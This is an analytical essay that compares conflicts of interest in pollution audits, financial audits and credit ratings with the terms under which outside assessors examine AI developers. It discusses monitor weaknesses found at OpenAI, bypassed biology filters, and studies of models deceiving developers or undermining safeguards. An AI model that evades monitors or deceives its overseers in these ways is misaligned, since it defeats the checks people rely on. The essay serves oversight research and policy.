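- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

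The colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors, which showed the researchers how honest the old system was. For fine particles from chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. According to the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Some factories were far cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors were inventing safe-looking numbers without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

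Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat measurements fell there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year). The same firm reported more pollution at factories it had been assigned than at factories that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

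The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

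The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. Honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, but it rarely went that far against factories slightly over the limit.

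Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so their experiment is good evidence for the package as a whole but weak evidence for central payment, or any other part, on its own. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. This hints that the change in pay mattered, but the comparison is over time, not randomised. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And an auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of measuring would have a reason to skip it.

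The evidence also covers only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking. The researchers estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

An AI assessor's work would be harder to re-check. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe a few days later. A second team can repeat a capability test if it gets the same model and test software, but it cannot check an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by measuring it again. Re-checking a sample also catches less cheating when there are few reports. The colleges repeated 20% of readings, so an auditor in Gujarat who invented ten had only an 11% chance of having none of them re-checked. If a regulator re-checked 20% of AI assessments, an assessor that issued three false reports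 in a year would have a 51% chance of escaping. With so few major models, a regulator would need to re-check most assessments, or all of them.

### Enron and the inspectors who followed

The United States took a different approach after its own auditors failed. Enron, an energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

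Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had collapsed. The prospect of Andersen losing its reputation had not protected Enron's shareholders. The partners who handled Enron gained from keeping that client happy, while the whole firm bore the risk.

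The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did not go that far. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the main new protection is the PCAOB's inspections. The PCAOB gets its money from a levy on public companies and brokers, which Canadian Accountant puts at $306 million after recent cuts, so audit firms do not hire their inspectors.

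Each year the inspectors pick some of each large firm's audits, mostly those they consider risky, and review the auditor's working papers. The most quoted figure is the share with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB (2026), which found deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits, cautions that such a finding does not necessarily mean the accounts were materially wrong. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor never checked that a client's stock was in the warehouse, even if all of it was there.

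The four largest firms' combined rate was 26% in the 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives the 2025 rates as 5% for both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Because inspectors favor risky audits, these figures don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient.

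The sudden improvement has raised suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 37% to 5% in two years. The post notes that the SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The reports also came out months later than the year before, and the board dated them weeks apart, which could mean some firms had persuaded it to remove findings. The post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) credits the firms with real progress.

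The calculation rules out luck only if the inspectors chose similar audits in both years. They still found faults elsewhere, as the rates for BDO and Grant Thornton show. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that they faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined. This is evidence against a general loss of rigor, but not against special treatment for the four largest firms. An outsider cannot tell from the 8% figure whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. Outsiders would have the same problem if a government body re-checked AI assessments and reported fewer problems each year.

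Discipline of auditors has also weakened. The PCAOB brought 37 cases in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

### How issuers can shop for a rating

Investors used to pay for credit ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. An issuer wants a high rating because it can then borrow more cheaply, and it can take its business to another agency if it doesn't get one.

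Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a 6 on a ten-point scale, and three agencies honestly rate it 5, 6 and 7. If the issuer publishes only the 7, investors who don't know about the other two ratings will pay too much. The issuer gains little by choosing when a bond is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but gains more as assets become more complex and honest ratings differ more. Adding agencies makes the problem worse because the issuer has more ratings to choose from, just as a company could gain more on Chatbot Arena by picking the best of more scores.

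AI risk is about as complex as the most complex assets, and assessors can defend a wide range of conclusions about it. A developer could therefore show its model to three honest assessors, publish only the most reassuring report, and mislead readers without anyone lying.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models rating agencies that do lie. An agency finds out whether an investment is good or bad, and the issuer pays only if it likes the rating. An agency that calls a bad investment good earns a fee now but loses future business if the investment fails and investors realize it lied, so it lies when the fee is worth more than the expected loss. This is the earlier condition for honest reporting, applied to the judge instead of the company. Lying is most profitable in a boom, when more investors take ratings on trust and failures are rarer.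 A second agency can make the market work less well because an issuer that dislikes one rating can buy another.

One partial remedy is to make the issuer pay before it knows the rating. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the main agencies to agree to this in 2008. The fee then depends less on the rating, but the issuer still decides which agency gets the next job.

### What happened to ratings

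S&P began charging issuers in 1974. Moody's already did and rated many of the same bonds, which allows a fairly clean comparison. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at the time.

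S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the switch to issuer-pay, agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors. Issuers may share more information with an agency they pay, and that information could matter most for weaker borrowers. It is less clear why it would matter more for issuers that pay higher fees. Issuer-pay may give agencies both more information and a reason to inflate ratings.

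The conflict did more damage with collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank sells in slices. Owners of the top slice get paid first, so that slice can earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are mediocre. The bank wants the top slice to be as large as possible because investors pay more for AAA-rated debt.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data on 916 CDOs from one of the three main rating agencies to compare the share of each deal that the agency's own model allowed to be rated AAA with the share that actually was. The actual share was larger by 12.1 percentage points on average. The gap was largest in the fifth of deals that did worst on the model, where the model allowed AAA ratings for 42.6% of the deal and the agency gave them to 69.4%. There was almost no adjustment in the fifth that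 did best.

Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the managers' experience or by extra protections such as insurance. Deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more, and the published version (Griffin and Tang 2012) reports the same pattern. If the adjustments had reflected useful knowledge that the agency's model left out, the adjusted deals should have held up at least as well as the others. The SEC had searched more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, so the comparison across hundreds of deals revealed a problem that the agency's emails mostly did not.

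Griffin and Tang could do this only because they had both the rating model's output and the final rating. An assessor that scores an AI model and then adjusts the score by judgment could publish both the original and adjusted scores, so that readers can check whether its adjustments mostly go in one direction.

Investors got less protection from a second credit rating than they thought. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had merely been hiding bad ratings, the slices with two good ratings should have been safer. The agencies also adjusted their ratings further upwards when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient, so they seem to have been matching each other to keep clients. Two assessors who depend on the same AI developer for work may likewise provide little more protection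 than one.

Competition seems to have hurt ordinary corporate ratings too. Fitch, the third main agency, issued under a tenth of ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, though its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share in an industry, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings there and those ratings became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

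Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about those industries could have caused the change. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations. One was that Fitch had grown where defaults were hard to predict, but company accounts predicted defaults just as well in those industries. The effect may not hold everywhere. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of how agencies rate governments, found that S&P and Moody's became more generous after Fitch gained market share but stricter after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

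### Penalties, and changing who pays

S&P and Moody's later paid more than $2 billion between them to settle US government claims over ratings from before the 2008 crisis, and both renewed their commitments to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana tested whether the agencies then behaved differently, using loans on which the borrower pays more interest if its rating falls. On a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, for example, a fall from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further fall to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. An impartial agency would ignore this difference when deciding whether to downgrade Disney.

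Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also appeared after a crash in commodity prices, when everyone could see which companies were in trouble, so borrowers hiding bad news probably doesn't explain it. They found no sign that the effect weakened after the agencies paid large settlements over mortgage securities. Those securities had been rated years earlier, and an analyst deciding whether to downgrade a company had little reason to expect another penalty.

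The banks that arranged these loans partly protected themselves by charging more where the conflict of interest was stronger. The funds that later bought the loans protected themselves much less, so the least informed investors bore most of the cost.

Having investors pay does not guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings can favour the positions that paying investors hold, unless the company's other investors are sophisticated enough to notice. If insurers paid for AI risk assessments, an assessor might exaggerate the danger to help them justify higher premiums. If a public body paid, it might want results that matched what its minister had promised.

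### Where reputation was enough

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the agencies' traditional defence, which is that their business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee is worth risking it. The argument is reasonable and partly right. Corporate ratings separated safe companies from risky ones well in industries where S&P and Moody's had little competition. Those agencies had thousands of clients, none of them very important, and enough companies defaulted for investors to judge how accurate the ratings were. The agencies also expected to keep earning high profits if investors continued to trust them. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues note some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

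The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, goes further and argues that issuer-pays produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher ratings went with fewer defaults over ten years. But ratings can rank investments correctly and still be far too high, as German banks' approved models ranked borrowers well while understating their risk. An investor who may buy only AAA securities needs them to be as safe as the agency says. Safety thresholds for AI are vulnerable to the same error, because they depend on how dangerous an AI model is, not on how it ranks against others.

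Reputation worked less well for CDOs, a new product with little history to judge it by. AI assessment has the same problem. Becker and Milbourn observe that feedback on credit ratings is slow and imprecise because defaults are infrequent, and AI catastrophes are far rarer than defaults. AI assessors also have very few developers as potential clients. An agency with 2,000 equally valuable clients risks 0.05% of its income by offending one, while an assessor with five risks 20%.

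### Five choices

The two professions and the Gujarat experiment differ in who selects the judge, who pays, who re-checks the work, who is liable for errors and who publishes the result.

| | Gujarat before | Gujarat experiment | US company audits | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The factory | Researchers, at random | A committee of the company's directors | The issuer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The company | Usually the issuer |
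| Who re-checks | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | The PCAOB, on a sample of audits | The SEC examines procedures but may not regulate the substance of ratings |
| Who is liable | The auditor could lose its certificate | The same, with lower pay for inaccuracy in year two | Audit firms, through fines and lawsuits | Agencies, though they often defend ratings as opinions |
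| Who publishes | The auditor reports to the factory and the regulator | The same | The company publishes the auditor's opinion, and the PCAOB its inspection findings | The agency, usually once the issuer has agreed to go ahead |

Who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays. If developers paid into a common pool but each still chose its assessor, a lenient assessor would still get more work. Random assignment removes that reward, but it suits simple measurements better than complicated ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where a newcomer needs a long time to learn a client's business, as a financial auditor does. An AI assessor that has to understand a developer's test software and internal systems would also need a long time. There may also be only a handful of competent assessors, and some may have worked for the developer before.

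Re-checking an assessor's work, as the PCAOB is meant to do with audits, can offset some of the conflict of interest that remains when a company hires its own assessor. It works best on the parts of an AI assessment that resemble an audit, such as whether a test result matches the logs. A second assessor can offer only another opinion on the assessment's predictions, and that opinion is worth little if the second assessor also wants the developer's business.

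Liability has to reach the people who make the judgment soon enough for them to care. Andersen's collapse and the agencies' settlements came years after the partners and analysts had earned their fees. If assessors were penalized only for missing a danger, they could avoid the penalty by calling every model dangerous. Paying them for accuracy, as in Gujarat, avoids this problem where someone can measure accuracy.

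A developer can shop for a favorable assessment only if it can withhold unwelcome reports. A developer that can withhold them can mislead people even with honest assessors, so it should have to disclose whom it has hired before the results come in. Regulators can also use publication as a sanction. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and releases them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. On September 1, it released parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB 2026). The policy gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but their clients don't learn of the problems in the meantime. A year's delay would do much more harm in AI, where a developer may release several models before the criticism of the first one becomes public.

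## Outside assessors at AI companies: selection, access, payment and publication

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let people from outside organisations work on their premises with some of their internal records. These embedded assessors can check claims that readers of a system card have to take on trust. But the developer still chooses whom to admit, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment there. It also usually has a say in what the assessors may publish.

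### Testing a model, reviewing an assessment, auditing a company

An outsider can test the model itself. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams covered areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception and hacking. The results don't depend on the developer's choice of tests, but they apply only to the version the developer provided.

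Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late. Some of the worst failures can happen earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally, and they depend partly on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use. The Hugging Face attack came out of internal testing, so no test of a finished product would have caught it.

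An outsider can instead review the developer's own assessment. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides this work into repeating selected tests, examining whether the tests measure what they are meant to, and tracing the argument from the results to the conclusion. For Claude Mythos 5.1, repeating the RNA test could have caught a scoring error. Someone reviewing the methods might have asked whether a crop-disease exercise provides much evidence about weapons, and someone reviewing the argument might have asked why four weaknesses outweighed such a strong result. The forum concedes that a review of methods cannot find mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

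The forum also counts outsiders who provide the developer with extra expertise or staff. They may improve a test, but they help with the developer's assessment rather than check it.

The broadest kind of audit covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, internal use of models and how the company makes safety decisions, because someone who studies only one component can misjudge the total risk. For example, a tester could have found that Anthropic's biology filters worked well during the eleven months when some contractor traffic bypassed them.

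METR (2025) announced a similar shift, from assessing single models to assessing each company's risk of losing control of its AI. Its first attempt, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models. One advantage of a joint exercise over a private contract is that a company's refusal to take part is conspicuous.

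### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. An AAL-3 auditor assumes still less, and an AAL-4 auditor has enough evidence to rule out deception on any point that matters.

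Suppose a developer claims that its biology filters check every conversation. At AAL-1, an auditor might send dangerous requests to the public model and read the company's description of where the filters run. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the configuration records and interview the engineers, which would probably have exposed a gap like Anthropic's. At AAL-3, the auditor might trace the traffic itself instead of assuming that the records were complete. At AAL-4, the auditor would need evidence that the company could not have faked, perhaps from equipment outside the company's control.

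The authors recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They also want pilots of the two highest levels, at which nobody can yet carry out a full assessment. At every level, a conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change.

They also propose rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, choose their own measures, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions, and standard terms would stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the PCAOB would check the auditors' work. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain work from the plan, which is a reason to read the case for more auditing with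 some care, although the independence rules would restrict them too.

### The terms, side by side

METR and Redwood Research tried embedding researchers at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff escorted the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

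OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. The terms were better for another assessment within a few weeks of this one, in which two METR employees and a Redwood researcher examined the Hugging Face attack over six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could state that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

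On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares them with the July pilot and with arrangements elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the assessor can see | Who may redact | Can the assessor disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, by agreement | Unclear | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | OpenAI | Not independently |
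| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also selects the employees Apollo may speak to | Unclear | Code, data, training records and unfinished versions of agreed models | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Yes, and it can explain their effect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models, during training | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | OpenAI; METR sets priorities within the agreed scope | Unclear | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | Unclear |
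| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety arguments | OpenAI | Yes, if they meaningfully affect the conclusions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October | Anthropic, by invitation | METR; Anthropic supplied free tokens | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Anthropic | Yes |
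| UK AI Security Institute at OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, by voluntary agreement | UK government | Unreleased model variants, internal policies, models' written reasoning | Unclear | Unclear |

The detailed publication terms matter most when an employee knows something that the records don't show. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule for such cases. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from unverified claims and still warns readers, although they won't learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

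Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. A company's unreleased models may be its most capable, so the public will not see results for the models it may most need to know about. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management and can press for changes, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

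Goodfire's role is closer to the extra help that the Frontier Model Forum describes. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but the reported sale discussions make it an awkward choice to assess OpenAI.

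The work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows what outsiders can do with deeper technical access. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that AISI tested protections against biological misuse using model variants with some safeguards removed, and met OpenAI weekly. AISI sent in more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its enforcement, engineering and training. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that the American counterpart, CAISI, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought they could not be exploited, but then combined them with another method in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within a business day. In these cases the developer and the tester both wanted the weaknesses fixed. Their relationship would be under more strain if the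 tester found that a model had crossed a threshold that was expensive for the developer.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Anthropic faced that harder test in November. In its August Risk Report, the company had acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A twofold speedup would cross its threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement with the private version it showed METR. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been true, but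 it left out how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs. They reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, it got only 1.4.

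METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the overall pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, just under the threshold of a doubling. If the overall pace is 3 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times, far over the threshold, and if the overall pace is 1.3 times, to about 1.24 times. An honest assessor could therefore put Anthropic on either side of the threshold.

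METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

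METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check much of the assessment, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might disagree.

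Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help competitors and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it does not explain why the public report had to use the wording "not yet by a factor of 2" when the private estimate was less certain, since that estimate would not show anyone how to go faster.

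### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On September 12, after Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. The November terms are narrower. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In a footnote to its announcement, quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

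NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with bad news about a manager might therefore reasonably decide not to contact Apollo.

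Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also questions how much they can achieve in a short visit. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team had two days on site and later returned twice. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the limits it describes come largely from OpenAI's and the assessors' own documents.

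OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavorable.

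These limits respond to a real worry. Reuters reports that AI companies fear an assessor who has worked inside one company might take its secrets to a rival. Security explains some of the restrictions better than others. Escorts and devices that never leave the building protect secrets without limiting what an assessor may ask, while a list of approved employees mostly limits what the assessor can find out. OpenAI has a fair case for refusing access to all of Slack, which would expose every project in the company, but it could let an assessor come on site and search the messages about one model or incident.

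The ban on withholding data because it is unfavorable is also hard to enforce. The same training record can contain both a trade secret and embarrassing information, and only OpenAI knows which was its reason for withholding the record. An independent person with access to the disputed material could judge whether the stated reason was genuine. Transluce can take such disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's committee, which is a partial remedy.

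The assessors had reasons to accept the terms. Transluce will see internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, a question that testing a released model cannot answer well. METR and Redwood accepted the July pilot's restrictions while expecting more openness later.

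A group that refused such terms would learn nothing from inside OpenAI, and OpenAI might pick someone more compliant. But every group that accepts makes it easier for OpenAI to say it has been independently assessed. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the work, but insists that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because OpenAI can reasonably start small but should not describe a limited pilot as the access it promised.

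### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who, a spokesperson told CNBC (2026), had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

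Both accounts could be partly true, since a conversation with an evaluator can involve information that company policy protects. An outsider would need the messages and the policy to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Fair or not, the dismissals give anyone who knows about an unreported failure a reason to wait for written permission before telling an assessor, and OpenAI gives that permission through its approved list. A contract could reduce employees' fear by promising that OpenAI will not punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions truthfully, at least about matters within the agreed scope.

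### Who pays

METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic or its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. METR can afford this because donors support it. CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff and is trying to assess companies that employ thousands.

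Donations free an assessor from relying on developers' fees, the most direct reason to please them and the one that inflated credit ratings. But the assessor still needs access. If it publishes a harsh report, it may not be invited back, and then it could not do the work its donors are funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks whether an auditor will lose business if its report looks unfavorable to a company. For a nonprofit, the equivalent loss would be access, and only a handful of companies are worth assessing.

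Anthropic will pay Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it is paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is large enough that losing the fee would not hurt it much, but it has other business with Anthropic through a partnership, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Enron's auditor had a similar problem, because about half its fees from Enron were for services other than auditing. Anthropic is also talking to METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funds.

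### What governments require

The law requires few of these arrangements. OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump presented this voluntary one-page agreement to AI executives in late September and called it "morally binding". It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but a company that picked a friendly one, showed it little and published nothing would not break any law.

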